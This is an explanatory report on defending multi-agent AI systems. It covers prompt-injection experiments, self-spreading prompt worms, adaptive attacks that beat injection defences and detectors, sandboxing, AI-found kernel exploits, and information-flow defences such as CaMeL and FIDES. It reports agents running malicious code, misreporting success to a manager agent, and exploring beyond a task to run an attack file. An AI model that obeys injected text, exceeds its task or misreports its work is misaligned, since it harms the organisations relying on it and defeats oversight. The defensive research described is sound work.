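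Triedman and colleagues tested five setups from three frameworks, with up to four models in each. They altered the agent that runs code so that it recorded each attempt and then stopped. They ran 60 trials for each combination of setup and model, covering two phrasings of the user's request and three styles of error message, with ten repeats of each pairing. When the attack started from a malicious web page, each setup's average success rate was between 45% and 64%. Standard prompt injections from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time.

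Testing a model's refusals is not enough, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show. GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when a user asked for it directly, but groups of agents running on GPT-4o complied in 58% to 90% of trials when the request arrived as an error report on a web page.

Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop an attack either. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the manager agent, which told it to run the program. One group of agents was asked only to describe a harmless file. After finishing, it explored the folder unprompted, found one of the attack files and ran it.

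Stealing data took more steps and succeeded in 3% to 65% of trials. It generally worked better when the manager agent used GPT-4o rather than the smaller GPT-4o mini, probably because a more capable manager is better at completing long tasks, including the attacker's. The models tested all date from 2024, and newer ones may be less likely to act on an error message that asks them to run something. But a manager agent still has to rely on other agents' reports, and attackers can write more convincing false reports.

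### Prompts that spread themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In 2024, several research groups showed that prompts could spread similarly. Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, moved through the email assistants of a simulated company and extracted confidential data. Prompt Infection, which Triedman and colleagues also describe, got groups of agents running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Agent Smith used an image instead of text, and its title claimed that a single image could jailbreak a million agents. However, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Agent Smith experiment took place in an abstract, unrealistic environment.

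A self-spreading prompt tends to weaken because agents reword what they pass on. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, infections travelled through chains of up to five agents and weakened mainly for this reason. One way to avoid this was to pass on a link to a web page, which stays the same however the agents describe it. Zha and Wang instead used language models to refine the wording until it survived summarising, and their worm crossed three agents running on different frameworks.

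Both teams worked only on test networks, but OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances when Zhang and colleagues studied it, so a real worm would have had many targets. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which limits what an agent can access, blocked the attack completely. However, none of the deployments the team observed had enabled the controls that would break the infection cycle.

Peigné and colleagues tried to make the agents themselves more resistant. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. To watch the instruction spread, they never sent it directly to the manager agent or the agent in charge of the robot. Two of the defences added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. Two others gave each agent a false memory of receiving an unrelated malicious request and refusing it. Each pair had a passive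 version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also works to stop the spread.

For each of five OpenAI models, the team ran 36 simulations without a defence and 36 with each defence. In a separate experiment, they measured cooperation by how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
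|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive seeded memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active seeded memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made agents much less cooperative, while seeded memories had almost no effect on cooperation. The evidence of a benefit is stronger for the active memory than for the passive one. The passive memory's gain was less than seven percentage points, with a standard error of about three points on each figure, so chance could explain some of it. GPT-4o mini did not benefit from the passive memory at all. Peigné and colleagues also used only 12 attack prompts and describe their attacks as simple.

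Seeded memories work much like poisoned ones, since both change what an agent does next by giving it a false record of the past. An attacker who can write to the memory could presumably seed an experience in which obeying a strange request turned out well.

### Can safe agents form an unsafe system?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues claim that agents that seem safe individually can still cause harm as a group. Testers judge an agent by what it does with its own information and tools, but harm in a group can depend on a combination that no single agent has. For example, the purchasing company's mail reader and payments agent could each pass its own tests and still cause harm together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the problem to differences in what agents know, small disturbances that grow as they spread, behaviour that emerges only in the group, and shared data that attackers can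 use as well as agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise attributes these risks to coordination and shared resources rather than isolated failures.

Triedman and colleagues' results for GPT-4o look like a clear example, but a sceptic could reply that the agents were never safe individually. Running a strange program because of an error message is a flaw in a single agent, which a tester could find by sending that agent the same message. On this view, the tests were too easy and composition is not the problem.

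This objection assumes that an agent can be safe against anything the other agents might send it and still be useful. This is difficult for the payments agent because it cannot phone the supplier and has to rely on somebody's record of the account number. Peigné and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much usefulness can be lost, since agents with passive safety instructions accepted only about half of the harmless requests.

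*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) offers a more direct test because it separates the effect of the group's design from that of the model. The researchers ran three single-agent misuse benchmarks on groups of agents, using six models and varying the agents' roles, connections and memory. In some groups a planner directed four specialists, while in others four equals could all communicate with one another. Some agents saw only their own history, and others saw every agent's actions and thoughts.

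*Architecture matters for multi agent security*, the team's online summary, reports that changing only the architecture could make the same model comply with a task it had refused. No design was safe in every environment, and the pattern of connections that was safest in one was the riskiest in another. The benchmarks measure whether users can misuse the agents, so the results may not apply to intruders. But the results are good evidence that nobody can judge a group's safety from its model alone.

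Groups can also be safer than their members. In some of Ahn and Chang's tests, the honest agents still gave the right answer a probability of 0.97 after a malicious agent had openly argued for a wrong one. But discussion no longer protected the team when the false claim came from the team's own memory.

The argument therefore shows that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but not that securing a group is impossible. Ordinary software has the same problem, and engineers often respond by checking the few actions that matter, wherever the request came from. If the payments agent could pay only accounts that a person had confirmed with the supplier, the fraud would fail on day 41 even though every earlier step had worked.

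### Why training models to resist is not enough

Developers can make entry and lateral movement harder by training models to ignore injected instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), a team with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences, including this kind of training, against attackers who adapt to them. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

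Developers often test such defences against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead tested 12 defences with attacks that adapt to the results of earlier attempts. In their search-based attack, a program proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The team also held a competition with more than 500 people. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

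Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of adaptive attacks. Two other defences rely on the wording of the prompt, one by marking trusted text with special symbols and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks raised the success rates against these two from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

Detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks, did little better. The adaptive search beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a company's normal procedure for rescheduling meetings. A detector could hardly block that text without also blocking ordinary office email. When compared on selected defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human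 participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores. Someone emailing the purchasing company would get no such help. But an APT that learned which model and detector the company used could buy access to the same products and practise in private. The company would then see only the finished attack, so watching for failed attempts would reveal little.

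The five models in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests differed widely in how well they resisted attacks, which suggests that training could improve the weaker ones. But an attacker could still succeed through repetition, as with the email filter that stops 99 of every 100 attacks. If further training cut an attack's success rate to 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would need a success rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

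An attacker might do worse than this calculation implies, because 1,000 similar emails could all fail for the same reason. They might also do much better, because a success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model. Nasr and colleagues raised rates of 1% or 2% to more than 95% by changing only the attacks. A more resistant model still helps against opportunistic criminals, but if an attacker keeps trying, the company also has to limit what its agents can do when an attempt works.

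## Isolation and privilege: operating-system security for agents

Operating systems have long had to run programs for users they don't fully trust, and to protect everyone else's data when one of those users makes a mistake or tries to steal it. Pirch and colleagues propose treating a language model as this kind of user. They assume that an attacker can make the model produce any output, in which case rules in the prompt no longer hold, but rules enforced by other software still can.

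### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that no commercially available system could support this safely, because a user who could write programs could exploit flaws in the operating system, take control of it and read everything.

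The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how a real system falls short. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system's help with input and output, and the hardware stopped enforcing this limit while most of the operating system was running. Engineers could count the operating system as part of the monitor, but the monitor would then contain 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Break-in tests could not replace verification, because a team can fail to find a flaw that exists.

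A small program between the payments agent and the bank could act as a reference monitor for payments. The easiest requirement to miss is that nothing can bypass it. If a developer has left the bank's access key in a setting that the payments agent can read, the agent can contact the bank directly without going through the program. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls agents as an operating system controls programs, explicitly requires that the agent have no other route to the same models, tools or stored data, including through leftover credentials.

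A monitor can work perfectly and still enforce a bad policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes between an administrator's mistake in writing rules that are too permissive and a developer's bug that makes the monitor skip a check. The purchasing company would need to review its payment rules to find the first error and its code to find the second. It would also have to trust whoever wrote the monitor. Anderson warned that anyone who builds or maintains such a system could leave a hidden way in, so an attacker could work through a supplier.

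### Least privilege, isolation, sandboxes and capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that engineers still use. The best known is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges they need to do their job. This limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

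An agent's task can change from one minute to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity. A payments agent that sometimes pays €60,000 for steel does not need permission to make payments while it answers a question about an old invoice.

Process isolation is one way to enforce part of the company's least-privilege policy. A process is a running program with its own area of memory. In the simplest version that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a hardware register holds the start and length of that area, and the processor blocks access to any address outside it. Only the operating system can change the register. This stops the web researcher's process from reading a key in the payments agent's memory, but both processes can still open the same file.

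A sandbox restricts what a program can reach outside its own memory, such as files, network addresses and other programs. Android phones use one to give each app its own area for files. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that administrators of company computers running Linux can use SELinux to limit the requests a process may make to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

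In operating-system security, a capability is an unforgeable permission that works like a ticket: whoever presents it may use the object it names. The usual alternative is an access control list, in which each object's owner records who may use it. Lists make confused deputies more likely. If the payments agent is on the bank's list, the bank will make every payment the agent requests, even one prompted by an attacker. If each payment needs its own ticket, a forged email can't trigger one, because the forger has no ticket to send with it. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for financial agents, in which a temporary authorisation covers one exact action. Someone still has to decide when to issue each ticket, and an attacker who can't forge one will try to deceive the issuer.

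Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's less famous principles also apply to the purchasing system. The first is to check every access and be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. Many agent applications offer such a shortcut, the "always allow" button. The second is to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, since each one is a possible path for information between users. The company's shared memory is a path between all five agents, and the steel fraud depended on it.

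### Where the analogy with operating systems breaks down

Pirch and colleagues match the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system. The runtime is the kernel. Tools are system calls, the fixed set of requests that programs can make to the kernel. Skills are programs, the model's context is memory, and timed jobs correspond to the kernel's scheduler. On this mapping, the runtime should check every tool call as a kernel checks every system call.

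In many current runtimes, the agent's main loop, tools, memory management and file access all run with the same privileges. A tool that an attacker controls can therefore change the software that is supposed to restrict it. Engineers could fix this by moving the checks into a separate, more privileged process.

Data execution prevention is harder to reproduce for agents. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so attackers used to send a program code disguised as data and trick the processor into running it. Modern processors let the operating system mark an area of memory as holding data, and they will not run anything stored there. This works because running an instruction and reading a number are different operations in the hardware. A language model has no separate operation for following instructions that could be blocked when it reads data. Developers use filters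 and special training to imitate data execution prevention, but Pirch and colleagues do not consider them a robust boundary.

The runtimes that Pirch and colleagues studied also lack process isolation, because they put every tool's results into one context. The researchers suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs and passing results on through defined channels, which would limit how far an injection spreads. But an agent that compares a supplier's quote with last year's contract needs both texts at once, so isolating them from each other would make the task impossible.

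System calls have narrow meanings, and almost every attempt to read a file on a Unix-like system goes through the same one. An agent, by contrast, may have a dozen ways to read a file, including a command line that can run anything. A malicious skill may also be able to replace a trusted tool with an altered copy. Pirch and colleagues recommend a fixed register of tools, checks on the arguments of each call, and narrow tools in place of a general command line. This approach works poorly for agents that operate a computer through its screen, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* acknowledges. Their main tool is the mouse click, and the operating system can't easily distinguish a click that opens a menu from one that sends €60,000.

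### Sixteen attacks on four runtimes

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source runtimes, the most popular project in each of four categories, to find out how much of this protection exists in practice. OpenClaw is the original and has the most features. IronClaw is a rewrite focused on security. Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra restrictions.

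The team designed 16 attacks. In 11, the attacker messages the agent as one of the people it is set up to talk to. In the other five, the agent installs a malicious skill. Each runtime had its own virtual machine, which the team reset to a clean copy before every run. Small monitoring programs inside the kernel recorded events such as file changes and network connections, so the result did not depend on what the agent claimed to have done. The team tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once.

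| Protection that the attacks tested | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface to tools | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total successful | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

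Two attacks worked on all four runtimes. In one, a user got the agent to reveal a secret that a different user had told it. In the other, the attacker got the agent to message a stranger. If the purchasing company's manager agent had the same weaknesses, someone who had taken over a warehouse clerk's account could ask it what the finance director had said about a contract, then have it send the answer outside the company.

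Sandboxing made the clearest difference. It stopped all five relevant attacks on Nanobot and four of the five on each of IronClaw and NemoClaw, and the two failures came from minor mistakes. But NemoClaw's container stopped none of the five attacks on isolation, because it surrounds the whole agent and these attacks happen inside it.

IronClaw and Nanobot have the same total, but four of the attacks needed features that IronClaw lacked, while only one did not apply to Nanobot. IronClaw resisted five of the 12 attacks that applied to it, and Nanobot resisted eight of 15. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default. The team switched it on because the project's documentation recommends it, so these results do not show that Nanobot is safer out of the box.

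Pirch and colleagues tested the other runtimes almost entirely with default settings, arguing that ordinary users can't be expected to know what stricter settings do. OpenClaw's score of 16 out of 16 therefore describes the product as most people install it. It would probably do better with its optional sandbox on, since that sandbox completely blocked the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The main results, which used the open-weight model Qwen3.5, understate how much the choice of model mattered. When the team repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without rewording the prompts, only five of the 16 worked. On IronClaw, six of the original seven still worked. In the seventh, an attempt to steal another user's secret, GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret but redacted it in its reply. The runtime had let the model read the secret, so the model's redaction was the only remaining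 protection. The drop from 16 to five on OpenClaw is weak evidence of lasting safety, given how much adapting their attacks helped the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

The study shows which attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed. It did not test chains of several attacks, and it excluded attackers with access to the host or its hardware. The projects are young and change quickly, so the scores apply to their spring 2026 versions.

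### What different sandboxes depend on

A company can sandbox its agents with several kinds of boundary, each of which holds only while certain components remain secure.

| Boundary | How it separates the agent | What must stay unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel shows the agent only its own files, processes and network | The host's kernel and the container's settings |
| WebAssembly | An interpreter or compiler confines a tool's code and lets it call only approved functions | That software, the approved functions and the system underneath |
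| Small virtual machine | The agent gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the processor and the host's settings |
| Separate hardware | The agent gets its own computer | The network services that both computers use and their administrators' accounts |

Containers use few resources and start quickly because they share the host's kernel. For the same reason, a single kernel flaw can give an attacker in one container control of the host and every other container on it.

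WebAssembly is a program format first developed for web browsers. It suits individual tools better than whole agents, because a tool needs only a few approved functions. IronClaw uses it to confine tools to the agent's workspace and a list of permitted web addresses. But IronClaw doesn't confine tools it reaches through an MCP server this way, so a company would have to restrict those by other means.

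An attacker who takes over the kernel of a small virtual machine, or microVM, still has to escape through the hypervisor to reach the host. Security specialists now recommend microVMs for untrusted programs, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. However, in July 2026, *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) listed a flaw that allowed an attacker to escape a virtual machine and take full control of the host on machines that use a particular AMD security feature.

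Agents on separate hardware share no kernel, hypervisor or processor. Anderson already wanted the Air Force to evaluate spreading an operating system's functions over physically separate machines. A second computer for payments would cost the purchasing company far less than one stolen payment, but it would be wasted if the same administrator password opened both machines.

None of these boundaries blocks an action that the company permits. If the payments agent is allowed to pay any account, it can pay the thief's account even from inside a microVM.

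### A permission set for the payments agent

The company could give the payments agent these permissions, with a small payment program on its own computer acting as the reference monitor.

| Resource | What the agent can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Read the order it is working on | Read other orders or change any order |
| Supplier bank details | See the supplier's name and the end of the account number | Change them, which only a named employee can do after phoning the supplier on a known number |
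| Payments | Ask the payment program to pay one approved order, once, within 24 hours | Choose the account or the amount |
| Bank access key | Nothing, because the payment program holds it | Read or use the key |
| Network | Contact the payment program and the language model | Reach the web, email or the other agents' computers |
| Files and software | Use a temporary folder that the runtime empties after each task | Write to the shared memory, edit its own instructions, open a command line or install skills |

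Suppose the manager agent approves an order for €60,000 of steel. An employee has to confirm it because it exceeds the company's €10,000 limit. The payment program then creates a capability that covers only this order and gives it to the payments agent. When the agent presents the capability, the program looks up the supplier's account in its own register, sends the money and cancels the capability. The false bank details that the mail reader wrote to the shared memory on day 1 have no effect, because the payment program never reads that memory. An injected instruction also cannot make the agent name another account, because the request has no field for one.

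The agent can still compare the invoice with the order, choose a payment date within the 24 hours and alert an employee when the figures don't match. The company gives up some automation, mainly when it takes on a new supplier or an existing one changes banks, because an employee then has to make a phone call.

The remaining risks now lie with other people and agents. An attacker might deceive the employee who makes the call, or persuade the manager agent to order unneeded steel from a genuine supplier. Employees may also stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit this fatigue, which is one reason to reserve approvals for large sums.

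These permissions don't protect the contracts, because the manager agent has to read them. *AgenticOS* (2026), another proposed operating system for agents, describes an agent that may read internal data, summarise it and write a report. Each step is allowed, but together the steps can carry secrets out of the company. A sandbox that checks each action separately will miss this, so *AgenticOS* adds labels that follow the data.

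### Can the kernel still be trusted?

Containers and most other protections on a single machine depend on the kernel having no flaw the attacker can use. The most relevant flaws allow local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run a program on a machine gains full control of it. A tampered package that the coding agent installs can already run code on the machine, so one kernel flaw could turn a supplier attacker into a host attacker. Someone who can only send text to the payments agent is much further from gaining that control, because that agent has no command line and installs nothing.

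AI systems found many kernel flaws in 2026. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had developed privilege escalation attacks on Linux and other operating systems without human help. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic was describing its own product, but outsiders have confirmed some of the model family's findings. FreeBSD, another operating system, credited two kernel fixes to a researcher "using Claude", as users noted in the forum thread *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*.

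In July, Nebula Security announced that its AI tool had found GhostLock, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2011. Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* reports that the demonstration gave an ordinary user full control in about five seconds and worked 97% of the time. The demonstration could also break out of a container.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a much larger search that OpenAI carried out in October with a model it had not yet released. One group of agents selected the parts of the Linux kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours, and a third group reproduced 1,724 of them. The last group wrote working attacks, which OpenAI traced to 948 distinct flaws.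 In an early run, 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed had used a different flaw from the one assigned, so OpenAI added an independent check.

The run cost about $1.2 million in computing, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. Hacking competitions have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for a similar attack, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. The figures are not quite comparable, because a prize also pays for a person's time and OpenAI's figure excludes its researchers' salaries. Even so, if attackers get models this good, criminal groups at RAND's OC3 level could afford kernel attacks that used to require rare expertise.

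Other evidence is less alarming. Sultan reviewed all 481 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in the first weeks of July and concluded that none required an emergency patch in general, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups. SecurityWeek reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists little more than two dozen Linux kernel flaws in its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. Cybernews cites a count of 5,976 kernel flaws published in 2026 alone, so most are probably never used against anyone.

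This should reassure a company worried about opportunistic criminals more than one worried about an APT. A flaw that matters only in one unusual set-up is still useful to an attacker whose chosen victim has that set-up. States also try to keep their methods out of public catalogues. The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems showed that even a leading AI company can wrongly assume an environment is isolated.

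### Faster patches and smaller kernels

Models that find flaws can also help fix them. OpenAI's system wrote a patch for every flaw it exploited, and the company argues that software makers will need automated patches to keep up. Ten days after the scan began, kernel developers had adopted fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for another 43, according to Help Net Security. Security researchers review each patch before it goes to the developers, which takes time but catches mistakes.

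A fix protects a computer only once it is installed. Linux developers fixed one privilege escalation flaw on 1 June 2026. The Hacker News' *Researcher Says AI Helped Develop Linux Traffic-Control Race Into Root Exploit* (2026) reports that eight weeks later, some distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that companies install) had still not fully patched it, although working attack code was already public. The purchasing company can install updates as soon as its distribution offers them, but it cannot make the distribution release them sooner. Fast patching also does not protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

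Defenders can also reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. Linux has more than 40 million lines, so even the 7% that OpenAI's agents examined comes to about 2.8 million. Removing unneeded permissions can put some of this code out of reach. For example, an AI system belonging to the security company XBOW found a Linux flaw that an attacker can use only with permission to administer the network. Many containers have that permission, but the payments agent doesn't need it.

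A microkernel takes this further by keeping only the most basic functions in the kernel and running the rest, such as file systems and device drivers, as ordinary processes. Pirch and colleagues see the same idea in Nanobot, which moves most functions out of its core and into tools. They caution that this only moves the risk, without improving security, unless the parts outside the core have fewer privileges.

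The microkernel seL4, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code and controls access through capabilities, comes closest to Anderson's third requirement. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as a mathematical specification requires. The proof rules out classes of error that AI systems keep finding in Linux, such as using memory after releasing it. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, seL4 prevents programs from reading or changing data without the right capability. The original proof took about 20 person-years, which helps explain why nobody has done the same for Linux.

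The proof holds only if the hardware works as its makers describe and the code that starts the system is correct. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate restrictions. The proof does not rule out timing leaks, where one program's running time reveals information to another. It covers only the kernel, so any drivers, network software or applications running on top can still have flaws.

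The purchasing company could still benefit from seL4 without moving everything to it. It could run Linux and the coding agent in one virtual machine on top of seL4, with the payment program in a separate compartment. An attacker who took over that Linux kernel would then have no direct way to read the bank's key.

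## Tracking where data came from: information-flow control

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, but not what may influence how it uses them. Suppose a small firm lets one agent read its mail and pay its bills. Both permissions are reasonable because bills usually arrive by mail, but together they let a forged bill influence a payment. A sandbox doesn't solve this either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a permitted email can still carry sensitive data out.

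Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. A rule can then allow a payment if the account number came from the company's supplier register, and block it if the number came from a stranger's email.

### How labels combine

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a secrecy (or confidentiality) label records who may read it. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). She ordered labels from less to more restrictive, so that any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything computed from two pieces of data gets the join of their labels.

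Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. Mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For secrecy, a label can be the set of permitted readers, and the join keeps only the readers who appear in both sets:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{finance, legal} ⊔ {finance, purchasing} = {finance}

If the manager agent compares a public web page with a contract that only finance and legal may read, the comparison keeps the contract's restriction on readers and is untrusted because the page may have influenced it. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt shaped a model's answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the join of every label in the prompt.

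Two rules then cover most cases. A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. Information leaves only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This secrecy rule would not prevent a prompt injection by itself, but it would limit what the injection could leak.

Someone still has to assign the initial labels. Costa and colleagues, for instance, assume that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. The software that assigns, stores and checks labels is part of the trusted computing base, so a host attacker can relabel a forged invoice as trusted. Labels mainly defend against content attackers, but they also constrain an insider agent if it cannot write its own labels.

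### Noninterference

The classic standard for secrecy is noninterference, from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It requires that secret data make no difference to anything an outsider can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the company's data that look the same to an outsider, written d₁ =ᴸ d₂. A program P satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

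d₁ =ᴸ d₂ implies P(d₁) =ᴸ P(d₂)

The two states might differ only in the steel contract's price. If the agents ask a rival supplier for a quote whenever that price is above €50,000, they violate noninterference even if the request never mentions the price, because the rival can learn something about it from being asked.

Costa and colleagues consider this standard too restrictive for agents because it would essentially rule out any publicly visible action after an agent reads a secret. They aim for a weaker property, explicit secrecy. For any given sequence of steps, the secret data must not affect the public results, but an observer may still learn something from which steps the agent takes.

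### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its "capabilities" are labels on data, unlike the unforgeable tokens called capabilities in operating-system security. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the labels record each value's sources and permitted readers.

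CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models and an interpreter. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the data the tools return. A quarantined model reads that data and extracts what the plan needs, but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan, keeps the results as labelled variables, and checks every tool call against the company's policies.

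Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL-based assistant to pay the steel supplier's latest invoice. An attacker has sent a forged invoice with a changed account number and a hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts.

| Step | What happens | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The privileged model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and pays. | Trusted, because it depends only on the employee's request |
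| Find | The interpreter fetches the forged invoice. | From an outside email |
| Extract | The quarantined model returns the thief's account number and €60,000. | From an outside email |
| Pay | A policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier register, so the interpreter refuses the call. | None, because no payment takes place |

The instruction to forward the contracts fails because the model that writes the plan never reads it and the model that reads it has no tools. Only the policy stops the changed account number. Without that policy, the interpreter would pay the thief, because the plan was to pay whatever account the invoice listed.

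*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without these policy checks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. With them, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with attacks hidden in tool results. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that two injections counted as successful in Debenedetti and colleagues' own evaluation of CaMeL. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as an attack because it searches replies for certain text.

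In an outside test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. The SecureClaw team had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code for the test. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe CaMeL's task performance more favourably, as comparable to that of other agents.

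The choice of model and the quality of tool documentation may explain some of this disagreement. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen that output, so it needs an exact description of the format, which many tools lack.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The increase is much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to anticipate every window that might appear. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded 13,120 output tokens without a defence and 456,105 with CaMeL, about 35 times as many.

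The interpreter must also be free of exploitable flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues against basing it on Python, because some Python features make programs hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the normal agent loop, so the model can choose its next step after each result. If a result would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to a tool, for example to forward an email it has not read.

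When the next step depends on what the email contains, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The purchasing company's agent might ask whether a supplier wants to change a delivery date. An attacker who controls the email can make the answer false, but can't fit an instruction into a single bit. A policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source while rejecting free text from it.

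The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Label checks greatly reduced the ordinary agent's performance in three environments because a single untrusted message restricted everything it did afterwards. FIDES recovered part of the loss but did worse on travel, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary actions and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. FIDES's score on travel rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

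Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuine successful injections against the ordinary agent without checks and none against any agent with checks. FIDES without checks allowed 21, so hiding the text was not enough to stop every attack. The benchmark's attacks determined which data fields counted as untrusted in these tests, an advantage a real company would not have.

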